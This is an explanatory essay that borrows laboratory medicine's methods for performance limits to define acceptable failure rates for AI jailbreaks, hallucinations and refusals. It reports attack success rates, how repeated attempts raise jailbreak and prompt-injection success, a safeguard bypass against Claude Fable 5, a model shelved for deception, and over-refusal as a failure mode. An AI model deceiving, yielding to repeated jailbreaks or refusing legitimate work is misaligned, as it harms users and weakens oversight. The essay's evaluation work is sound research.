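# Setting acceptable failure rates for AI safety behaviours, using the methods of laboratory medicine

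## What an acceptable failure rate is and how laboratories came to set one

An acceptable failure rate for an AI model is the largest share of occasions on which the model may do what it should not, or fail to do what it should, and still count as fit for a stated use. Current models all fail some of the time, and no test can show that a model never will. A model that passes 1,000 trials without a failure may still have a true failure rate of 3 in 1,000, since a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty. Anyone who releases, buys or licenses a model therefore has to decide what rate of failure to accept.

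AI developers seldom state an acceptable failure rate as a number. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception. Describing those levels as high implies that some lower level would have been tolerable.

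Medical laboratories have worked on a similar problem for more than sixty years. Their analysers are never exactly right and doctors act on the results, so somebody has to decide how wrong a result can be before it is unsafe to use. The profession has settled on three bases for setting that limit: the effect of error on patients, the natural variation of the thing measured, and the best performance that laboratories have reached. It is still unclear whether any of them can produce a usable limit for an AI model, and the answer may differ between behaviours.

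### Three behaviours that need a limit

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that make a model give help it ought to withhold. Suppose a model refuses to write an email that impersonates a bank and asks customers for their passwords. The user then says the email is for a staff training course, and the model writes it. Evaluators summarise such trials as an attack success rate, the share of attempted jailbreaks that a grader judges successful. The grader is the person or second AI model that decides whether an output counts as a failure.

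A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a lawyer asks for precedents and the model cites a case, with a judge and date, that does not exist. Nobody had attacked the model. The lawyer wanted a correct answer and could not easily tell that this one was wrong.

Dangerous-capability refusal means that a model declines to help with tasks that could enable mass harm, such as biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The failure is a missing refusal, as when somebody asks outright for software that would disable the pumps of a city's waterworks and the model supplies it. A jailbreak can lead to the same result. The opposite failure, over-refusal, is declining a legitimate request, as when a model will not tell the waterworks' own engineer which pump controllers need a security update. A model that refused everything would never miss a refusal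 but would be useless, so a limit on missing refusals means little without a figure for over-refusal.

For all three behaviours, the failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of defined occasions. The limit is the highest failure rate that someone accepts for a stated use.

### The laboratory's vocabulary, through one blood test

HbA1c is haemoglobin, the pigment in red blood cells, with sugar attached. The amount in a blood sample reflects a person's average blood sugar over recent weeks, and British doctors use it to diagnose type 2 diabetes. A result of 48 millimoles per mole (mmol/mol) or more indicates diabetes, and a result from 42 to just under 48 indicates pre-diabetes. The measurand is the quantity a test is meant to measure, which here is the HbA1c in the patient's blood.

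Suppose a laboratory runs one tube of blood through its analyser five times and gets 46, 47, 48, 49 and 50. The blood hasn't changed, so the scatter comes from the method. Laboratories call this scatter imprecision. They usually express it as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, which in this example is 1.6 divided by 48, or about 3.3%. Some methods are far more precise. *Applying the Milan models to setting analytical performance specifications*, by Jones, Bell and colleagues, gives an average CV of 0.5% for tests of sodium in blood serum.

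Bias is a constant deviation from the true value. Repeating the test doesn't reveal it, because an analyser that reads 3 mmol/mol too high will do so every time. The MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, described a case in *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025). This make of analyser gave results that were too high, and doctors told some patients that they were diabetic or pre-diabetic when they were not. Laboratories first reported the problem in April 2024. Sixteen hospital trusts used the machines, and at least 55,000 people in England needed another blood test, as the BBC reported in *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*. Many of them may have been correctly diagnosed. One woman who was misdiagnosed took the maximum dose of metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, for four months and had stomach trouble and dizziness during that time.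 NHS England rated the clinical risk of harm as low.

An error of this kind causes wrong diagnoses in patients whose values are close to the threshold. If the analyser adds 3 mmol/mol, a patient whose true value is 46 gets a reading of 49 and a diagnosis of diabetes, while a patient whose true value is 35 gets a reading of 38 and no diagnosis. The misclassification rate is the share of patients whom test error puts on the wrong side of a decision threshold. It depends on both the analyser and how many people have values near that threshold.

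An error too small to matter for one person can also matter for a population. In *Glycated haemoglobin measurements from UK Biobank*, Young, McDonald and Shields studied 1,039 people with no diagnosis of diabetes. They compared two HbA1c results for each person, taken within 100 days of each other, one from a large research project and one from their family doctor's records. The research results averaged 2 mmol/mol lower, possibly because the project had kept its samples frozen for years. Few doctors would change a treatment over that difference, but the two sets of results gave different numbers of people with diabetes and pre-diabetes. Both sets came from laboratories enrolled in external quality schemes and met the standard for clinical use.

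A performance specification is a numerical statement of how good a test must be to serve its medical purpose. In *Strategies to define performance specifications in laboratory medicine*, Panteghini, Ceriotti and colleagues specify that for patients already under treatment, an HbA1c result of 58.5 mmol/mol should be within 9.4% of the true value, because a larger error could move the patient into the category of good or poor control by chance. A specification must also name the property it limits. Jones and colleagues explain that a limit on bias applies to the average of several measurements, one on imprecision to their scatter, and one on total error to each single result. According to Horvath, Sandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Model 1b analytical performance specifications*, regulators use such figures to decide whether a device may go on sale, laboratories use them to check new batches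 of reagent, and health services and insurers use them to decide what to buy. AI developers, regulators and corporate customers would want a limit on failure rates for much the same decisions.

### From Stockholm to Milan

The early proposals for numerical limits, in the 1960s and around 1970, already took different starting points. One rule set the tolerable error at a quarter of the reference interval, the range in which most healthy people's results fall. Others began from what clinicians said they needed, or from how much the measurand varies in the body. Recommendations piled up over the next decades without agreement, and in the late 1990s a contentious draft of an international standard brought the matter to a head. In April 1999 more than 100 specialists from 27 countries met in Stockholm and agreed on a ranking of methods, from best to worst:

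1. the effect of test performance on patient outcomes in specific clinical settings;
2. its effect on clinical decisions in general, estimated from biological variation or from clinicians' opinions;
3. published recommendations from professional bodies or experts;
4. goals set by regulators or by the organisers of external quality assessment, in which many laboratories test the same sample and compare results;
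5. the current state of the art.

Users were meant to choose the highest level that was available and suited their purpose. Fifteen years later, many quality assessment schemes were still using the fifth level.

The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine reopened the question at a conference in Milan in November 2014, with 215 participants from 41 countries. The resulting consensus statement, *Defining analytical performance specifications* (Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues, 2015), reduced the five levels to three models. It dropped expert recommendations and regulators' goals as separate levels. Jones and colleagues give a good reason for this change, which is that such recommendations always rest, directly or indirectly, on one or more of the three models. A figure in an official document still needs a derivation, and the same would be true of a figure for AI.

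Model 1, the outcome-based route, bases the limit on the harm that errors cause. A direct study compares patient outcomes when laboratories use tests of different quality. An indirect study estimates, often by simulation, how many classifications or decisions a given error would change and how that would affect patients. The advantage, according to the statement, is that the method deals with outcomes that matter to patients and society. The main disadvantage is that it works only where the links from test to decision to outcome are straightforward and strong. The results also tend to reflect the quality of the tests in use at the time and may vary with the method, population and healthcare setting.

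Model 2, the variation-based model, compares a test's error with natural biological variation. A person's sodium or cholesterol fluctuates around a set point (within-subject variation), and set points differ from one person to the next (between-subject variation). If the test's error, or "analytical noise", is small compared with this variation, a better analyser would add little. The formulas for this comparison need data from repeated samples of the same people. The method's advantage is that it suits most measurands for which such data can be obtained. Its weakness is that the data may be unreliable, so someone has to check that the people studied were in a steady state, that the interval between samples was appropriate, and that neither illness nor the concentration of the measurand distorted the figures.

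Model 3, the best-achievable route, bases the limit on current performance. The limit can be the highest level technically possible or the level that a certain percentage of laboratories reach; Jones and colleagues mention 80% as an example. Performance data are readily available, but what laboratories can achieve may have no relation to what patients need. For example, the body keeps sodium so steady that routine tests, despite a CV of 0.5%, generally miss even the minimum specification for imprecision under Model 2. According to the statement, when the best laboratories fall short of a need in this way, the technology has to improve.

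The ranking of the three models is less firm than the statement's layout suggests. Sandberg and colleagues call them a simplified hierarchy and prefer Models 1 and 2. Two years later Panteghini and colleagues, several of whom had signed the statement, wrote that the models "do not necessarily constitute a hierarchy", because they start from different principles and suit different measurands. Both groups ask that every proposed specification come with its rationale, source and a judgement of the evidence behind it. The statement also allows one measurand to have several specifications. Blood glucose tests may need different limits in intensive care than in home monitoring by people with diabetes. Similarly, a hallucination limit for an AI medical assistant may not suit a tool for drafting fiction.

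### Error in the system and error in the measurement

A laboratory specification limits the error of a measuring instrument, whereas an AI limit restricts how often a system misbehaves, and that system is usually not measuring anything. Measurement happens when somebody evaluates the system, and the evaluation has its own errors.

If a model hallucinates in 20 of its answers to 1,000 factual questions, its true failure rate is 2%. A grader that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 of the 980 sound answers will report 28 failures, or 2.8%. If the limit is 2.5%, the model meets it but fails the evaluation. A more lenient grader could pass a model that should fail. Laboratories call this kind of error bias, and asking more questions will not remove it. The evaluation also has imprecision, because even with a perfect grader, one set of 1,000 questions might produce 15 failures and the next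 set 25.

The laboratory comparison applies in two ways. When people act on a model's answers, some of which are wrong, the model corresponds to the analyser and the limit on its failure rate corresponds to a performance specification. When an evaluator tests the model, the evaluation is the analyser, the failure rate is the measurand, and the limit is a decision threshold, like 48 mmol/mol for diabetes. The three Milan models apply mainly to how often the AI model may fail, and a separate number is needed for how accurate the evaluation must be. Laboratories have a comparable pair of numbers, because they check their analysers against reference materials that are themselves uncertain. Panteghini and colleagues report a recommendation that the uncertainty of the highest-grade references be at most one third of what the specification allows for patients' results.

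### Where the comparison may hold and where it may break

Laboratory methods and AI models are comparable partly because of their scale. A laboratory method serves thousands of patients and a popular model serves millions of users, so an error too small to trouble any one person can add up. Harm is also indirect in both fields, because it occurs only when someone acts on the error, as when a doctor prescribes treatment based on a wrong HbA1c result or a lawyer files a precedent that a model invented. The size of the harm therefore depends on what people do next and on what they would have done otherwise. For dangerous requests, considering what people would have done otherwise leads to the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. Neither field has an error-free method, so demanding zero error would not settle what failure rate is acceptable.

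In both laboratories and AI systems, other stages of the process affect whether a single error gets through. Sandberg and colleagues treat the analyser as one stage in a process that begins before the sample reaches the machine and ends after the result leaves it, and they would like specifications for the whole process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of precautions: training the model to behave, confining it to closed-off test environments, blocking harmful exchanges and monitoring use. If the model fails to refuse a request, a later safeguard may still block the response, so the failure limit for the model alone is different from the limit for the complete service.

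Attackers are a more serious difficulty because, unlike blood samples, they adapt to the system being tested. People who want forbidden help try one wording after another and share the ones that work, so the attack success rate can rise within a week even if the model has not changed. A limit derived from last month's attacks may therefore be of little use for judging next month's. This affects jailbreaks far more than hallucinations, because a user who gets a hallucination generally wanted the model to succeed.

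Laboratory methods may also be unsuited to rare catastrophes, because they deal with errors that are common enough to count and mostly harm one patient at a time. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the Astra model as the company's first at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. If such a model received 1,000 seriously dangerous requests a day and wrongly helped with one in 10,000, it would fail about once every ten days. That rate would be excellent if the failures were invented legal precedents, but it might be intolerable if they were working attacks on hospitals or power grids. There are also too few past disasters to calculate the expected harm from such attacks.

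## Defining the failure and what it is counted against

A failure rate of one in 10,000 has no definite meaning until someone states what the 10,000 are. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages. A thousand of them are jailbreak attempts by 100 people, and 50 of the attempts, made by 40 of those people, succeed. The model has failed on 0.005% of messages, 5% of attempts and 40% of attackers. All three figures are correct, so a developer who had promised to keep failures below 1% could cite the first and claim to have done so.

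### What a specification has to state

Jones and colleagues require any laboratory specification to have a setting, a property and an aim. The setting is where the limit applies. A laboratory that certifies reference materials, for example, needs a tighter limit than one that tests patients. The property is what the limit restricts, such as bias or imprecision. The aim is what the limit is for. Regulators typically set wide limits that only very poor laboratories fail. Other limits are meant to stop good performance from slipping, push the weakest laboratories to improve, or give manufacturers a target that no current method can reach.

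All three carry over to AI. Here they are filled in for three imaginary products:

| Behaviour | Setting | Property | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A public chatbot with all its safeguards on, facing people who may try each forbidden request up to 1,000 times | Share of forbidden requests that get usable help at least once | Regulatory: keep clearly unsafe products off the market |
| Hallucination | A tool that summarises hospital letters for doctors, with the letters supplied | Share of summaries containing at least one statement that the letters do not support | Maintenance: a new version must be no worse than the old one |
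| Dangerous-capability refusal | A coding assistant open to anyone, asked outright and without tricks | Share of harmful requests that get help, and share of legitimate requests that do not | Improvement: bring the weakest products up to the level of the rest |

The setting has to cover the test conditions in some detail, because failure rates can differ greatly between them. One example is prompt injection, a relative of jailbreaking in which someone tries to make a model follow instructions that it should ignore. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but on 3.77%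 of those hidden in material such as emails and web pages, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A buyer who knew only the lower figure for either model would badly underestimate the risk of using it to read email or operate a computer.

### Jailbreaks: attempts, conversations and attackers

The rate per attempt is the easiest to measure. It is also the least informative about a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

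1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 0.1% and K is 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. So a model that resists 999 attempts in 1,000 would fail at least once for most people who tried 1,000 times.

Counting by conversation falls in between. In the earlier example of the fake bank email, the model refused the first message and complied with the second. That is one failure in two messages, or one failure in one conversation. The conversation is a good unit for a product whose users mostly ask for something, try again once or twice if refused, and then give up, but a poor one for attackers, who can open a new conversation whenever they like.

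The 63% assumes that every request has the same failure rate, which is probably wrong. In a test with 1,000 forbidden requests, a model might help with ten of them one time in ten and never help with the other 990. Its average failure rate would still be 0.1% per attempt, but an attacker who tried every request 1,000 times would get help with only those ten, which is 1% of requests rather than 63%.

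Real results also depart from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, had success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% at ten and 99% at 100. Some targets evidently resisted far more attempts than the average suggested.

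Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to allow for such differences. They make a modest number of attempts, n, at each forbidden request and estimate how widely the chance of success varies between requests. That spread gives them an exponent, α, which governs how fast the remaining resistance wears away:

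success by N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success by n attempts) × (n/N)^α

If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 70% will have succeeded after 1,000. The researchers used results from 100 attempts to predict results at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

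Their model still assumes that repeated attempts at one request are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the model predicts, and one who keeps sending near-copies of the same message may succeed less often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators publish both per-attempt and cumulative rates, and state how varied the attempts were and what happened after an early success.

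Repetition can matter even when nobody uses an attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries each, 25 of the 50 had succeeded according to their strictest grader, and about 42% according to an informal reading by hand. The model is old and the sample small, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But the results show that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

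A jailbreak limit is therefore best stated per forbidden request, with a fixed allowance of attempts. For example, "no more than 5% of forbidden requests succeed within 1,000 attempts" can be tested. The allowance could also be set in hours or money.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers do not publish their failure rates in a common unit. VentureBeat found that, for prompt injection, Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.8's results on one benchmark at one, ten and 100 attempts, while OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5. Anyone setting a limit based on other models' results needs to know whether such figures are comparable.

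*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare. For example, comparing two-year survival under one cancer treatment with three-year survival under another would not show which treatment works better. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to.

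Their main case of incoherence is a published comparison of two attack methods, which had success rates of 89% and 31%. The winning method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the losing one had a single response. If a model has a 1% chance of complying on each try, 392 independent tries will succeed at least once about 98% of the time, so the gap may reflect little besides the number of tries. They also checked a different study by sampling 50 responses from Llama 2 to each of the study's 160 requests, without any jailbreak, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of the study's 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, and many of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent power of those jailbreaks came from repetition.

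Validity can fail because of the requests themselves. The same 160 requests were meant to break the usage policies of AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the category of political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The study would record two failures for a model that answered the two allowed requests, even though the model had done nothing wrong.

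The definition of success can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues applied different graders to one family of attacks on three small models. A grader that checked only for stock refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A grader that scored whether the response was specific and convincing counted four, or 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request. Which grader is stricter can depend on the attack, though. For another attack, the second grader counted 56 successes where a third, trained on human preferences, counted none.

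The narrower definition is more useful for a limit on dangerous help, since a response that restates the question harms nobody. A company worried about offensive replies might reasonably prefer a broader one. In both cases, the failure has to be defined before the limit is set, because those models would have passed or failed a 5% limit depending only on the grader.

### Hallucinations: claims, answers and abstentions

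An answer may contain one factual claim or 50. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors fall at random, an answer with 20 claims has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error. The same model could therefore meet a limit of 5% per claim and fail a limit of 5% per answer by a wide margin. A model can also lower its per-claim error rate by padding its answers with statements that are hard to get wrong.

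The better unit depends on how people use the output. A lawyer who files a brief with one invented precedent is in trouble no matter how many real ones it cites, so the brief is the natural unit. An editor who checks an article line by line cares more about how many corrections each page needs, so the claim is a reasonable unit.

When a tool works from a source document, an error can be a false statement or one that the document does not support. If a hospital letter wrongly states that a patient is allergic to penicillin and the tool's summary repeats this, a grader who knows the patient's history will object, but one who only compares the summary with the letter will not. The reverse happens if the summary adds the patient's correct blood group, which the letter never mentions. For a summarising tool, the sensible measure is the share of statements that the source does not support, because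 doctors need to know that the summary matches the letter. A general chatbot answering from memory has no such document, so the grader must establish the truth by other means.

When a model can abstain, meaning it declines to answer because it lacks the information, its failure rate depends on whether failures are counted against all questions or only the ones it answered. Suppose two models face the same 1,000 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 100 wrong. Model B answers 500, gets 50 wrong and abstains on the rest. Model B fails on 5% of all questions, half of Model A's rate. As a share of answers given, both rates are 10%, which is the risk a person takes by acting on an answer from either model. The rate per answer fits the harm better, but it needs to be reported with the abstention rate, because otherwise a model that answered only a few easy questions would look perfect.

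### Refusals: two error rates

Describing the accuracy of a diagnostic test requires two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. For refusals, a harmful request corresponds to a person with the disease, and a refusal corresponds to a positive result. Sensitivity is then the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and specificity is the share of legitimate requests that it helps with. Subtracting sensitivity from 100% gives the rate of missing refusals, and subtracting specificity from 100% gives the rate of over-refusals.

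Lowering the HbA1c threshold for diabetes would catch more people who have the disease but also mislabel more people who don't. AI developers face the same trade-off. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen exchanges and block those that look like dangerous cybersecurity work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It later added a classifier that blocks one reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The post doesn't quantify that increase, so an outsider can't judge whether the trade-off was a good one.

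Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate model can refuse many more legitimate requests than harmful ones. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a model with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity will refuse 99 of them and help with one. It will also refuse 9,999 legitimate requests, about 100 for every harmful one it refuses.

Someone also has to decide which requests belong in which group. In July 2026 Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The categories in between cover tasks that help both attackers and defenders. Penetration testing, in which an organisation pays experts to break into its systems, is legitimate work, but Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block it until the company can better identify trustworthy users. If an evaluator counts such requests as legitimate, the measured specificity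 falls even though the model has not changed. A specification should therefore list the disputed kinds of request and how to count each one. It should also cover partial refusals, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, and the user may still get an answer.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The grader has a sensitivity and a specificity of its own. Its true-positive rate is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags by mistake. If p is the true failure rate, the grader will report

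observed rate = true-positive rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and reports failures in 2% of outputs. The true failure rate is then (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. Roughly half of the reported failures are false alarms.

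The method breaks down when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, 100,000 outputs will contain 100 failures. The grader will catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 999 sound outputs, for an observed rate of 1.09%. A model that never failed would score 1.00%. In a test of 1,000 outputs, the two models would receive about 11 and 10 flags, a difference that chance could easily produce. A larger test helps only if the evaluator knows the grader's specificity very precisely. If the specificity were 98.9% instead of 99%, the perfect model would score 1.10%, which is worse than the failing model's score at 99%.

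*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also concludes that false positives dominate the error in content moderation when violations are rare. Sometimes the observed rate falls below the false-positive rate, and the formula returns a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to measure how often reviewers make similar points, sets such results to zero. In a safety test, such a zero would mean only that the grader could not detect the failures.

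A grader with low sensitivity has the opposite problem of missing real failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI grader that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a set of customer-service-style transactions. A near-zero failure rate from such a grader is almost no evidence of safety, because failures may be common but go unflagged.

When failures are rare, it is practical to have people check every output that the grader flags. In the example with 100,000 outputs, they would read 1,089 and confirm 90 as real failures. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 100, the true number of failures. This removes the false alarms, but it still relies on a good estimate of the share of failures the grader misses.

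That estimate may not carry over from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time and a grader that classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The grader still reports a failure rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. This happens if it catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its sound outputs, but catches 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its sound outputs. Anyone who applies a limit to several models needs to check the grader against human judgements for each of them.

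### Severity and the Claude Fable 5 dispute

A failure rate gives every failure the same weight, even if the count is perfect. Suppose one model complies with 40 of 1,000 forbidden requests, but each time gives the user only what any search engine would have found. Another complies with 2 of 1,000 and supplies a working attack on a power grid each time. Under a 1% limit, the first model would be rejected and the second accepted.

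In June 2026 a disagreement of this kind led Anthropic to withdraw a commercial model. The company had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected security partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models for all users.

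In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the demonstration had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

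David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, put the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails between the public model and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes him as describing the issue as one that, "while serious, should be easily resolved". His post was a political adviser's account, not a technical assessment. Anthropic says the government's letter also gave no details of the security concern.

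On 30 June Anthropic published the results of its own tests, in which several less capable models had found the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted its controls that day, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the decision doesn't show that officials had accepted Anthropic's view of the original finding. Four days earlier, the think tank CNAS (2026) had written that the exact severity "remains contested".

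Both sides agreed that somebody had got past a safeguard, so a simple count would have recorded one jailbreak whichever side was right. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what its output added to the tools attackers already had, while Sacks judged it by the capabilities the safeguard was supposed to protect. Anthropic's evidence on the specific outputs is detailed, and nothing the administration published rebuts it. But those outputs show only what the researchers obtained, and officials could reasonably worry about what else the same technique might unlock.

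Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July, tries to deal with both concerns. It grades a cybersecurity jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Four scores determine the grade:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
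- how easily someone could discover it.

If the first score is zero, the grade is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. On Anthropic's evidence, the outputs in the Amazon report would probably be graded CJS-0. A specification can set a separate limit for each grade, allowing some CJS-1 failures but almost no CJS-4 failures.

The same finding can receive a lower grade on this scale as other tools improve, which makes it hard to set a lasting limit. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that came to light in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw at that time would have received a serious grade, but one that finds it today receives CJS-0 because every security scanner can detect it. A developer's record could therefore improve simply because rival models had become more dangerous. To prevent this, a specification needs to name the baseline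 tools and give the date they were last reviewed.

Who assigns the grades also matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that developers have a commercial reason to give low grades to reports about their own models, and often grade them by unpublished rules that differ between companies. They support Anthropic's scale but want an independent body to apply a common standard to reports about every developer's models.

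## How laboratories derive limits from patient outcomes

To derive an outcome-based limit, a laboratory starts from the harm a wrong result can do and works back to the largest error it can allow. In the Milan scheme, direct studies of that harm are Model 1a, and indirect studies, mostly simulations, are Model 1b. In practice, outcome-based limits come from Model 1b.

### Why the ideal trial hardly exists

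The ideal Model 1a study would be a randomised trial. Doctors would treat half the patients using results from a precise analyser and half using results from a less precise one, and researchers would compare the patients' health months or years later. *Towards a framework for outcome-based analytical performance specifications* (Smith, Shinkins and colleagues, 2019) lists ethics, money and time as the obstacles. *Moving to practice with the application of Milan model 1b-based analytical performance* (Panteghini, 2025) describes such studies as very difficult and costly.

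A trial comparing the outcomes of patients tested on two analysers would have to be huge, because most patients would get the same treatment whichever analyser tested their blood. Suppose the better analyser lowered the rate of a serious complication from 2.0% to 1.8%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need more than 70,000 patients in each group. It would also show only which analyser was better, so to find a limit, researchers would need several groups, each with a different amount of error.

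According to *Frameworks of health outcomes for performance specifications in laboratory medicine* (Bossuyt, 2026), laboratories have had little success with outcome-based methods so far, partly because test results affect health only indirectly and partly because specialists disagree about what an outcome is. Some count the test result itself, while others count the start of a treatment. The paper reviews seven general frameworks for health outcomes, many of which build on the World Health Organization's 1948 definition of health as physical, mental and social well-being. By that definition, even a correct diagnosis is only a proxy for an outcome, and most existing studies measure only proxies.

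More accurate tests do not always produce better health. A mediocre device that gives a rural clinic an answer in ten minutes may do more good than an excellent laboratory 200 kilometres away, if patients would otherwise go home untreated. A trial that compared only the accuracy of the two would not measure this benefit.

Studies that could support outcome-based limits are therefore still uncommon. Direct trials are difficult, and Smith and colleagues also blame a lack of awareness of the indirect methods and a lack of guidance on using them.

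### Simulating the harm in three steps

Smith and colleagues reviewed 82 studies that estimated the consequences of test error indirectly. The studies used many techniques, but nearly all followed the same three steps.

Researchers first give each imaginary patient a true value, which they either take from real patients' results or draw from a bell-shaped distribution with a realistic average and spread. Real results already contain some error. Most studies ignored this, but a few corrected for it by subtracting the known imprecision. If results have a standard deviation of 5 and the analyser's error has a standard deviation of 3, the true values have a standard deviation of 4, because the squares of the standard deviations add up (16 + 9 = 25).

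The second step adds error. A typical formula is

measured value = true value + (true value × random draw × CV) + bias

The random draw comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is usually between −2 and 2. The computer repeats this for perhaps 10,000 patients for each combination of CV and bias being studied.

The third step is to count the consequences. Most studies count misclassified patients. Some also count wrong treatments or harm to health, and nine of the 82 studies estimate costs.

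### Glucose meters and insulin doses

The best-known example is the handheld meter that people with diabetes use to check their blood sugar. Many patients or nurses use the reading to look up the insulin dose in a table, so a wrong reading can lead directly to a wrong dose. James Boyd and David Bruns simulated this in a 2001 paper, and Smith and colleagues trace the formula above to that paper.

To illustrate the method for one patient, an invented dosing table prescribes 4 units of insulin for a glucose level from 10 to 12 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and 6 units from 12 to 14. The patient's true level is 11.5, and the meter has a CV of 5% and no bias. If the random draw is 1.2, the meter shows 11.5 + (11.5 × 1.2 × 0.05), or about 12.2, and the patient takes 6 units instead of 4. If the draw is −0.5, the meter shows 11.2 and the dose is right. Over thousands of draws, about 20% of the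 doses are wrong. A bias of 0.3 mmol/L raises this to about 36%. For a patient whose true level is 11.0, in the middle of the range, the unbiased meter gives the wrong dose about 7% of the time.

Boyd and Bruns ran the simulation for true glucose levels from 8.3 to 25.0 mmol/L. Between 8% and 23% of insulin doses were wrong when the meter's total error was 5%, and between 16% and 45% were wrong when it was 10%. For 95% of doses to be right, the meter's bias and imprecision both had to be below 1% or 2%, depending on the patients' average glucose and the dosing table. For years the international standard for these meters was far looser, requiring only that 95% of readings be within 20% of the reference value, or within a fixed amount at low concentrations.

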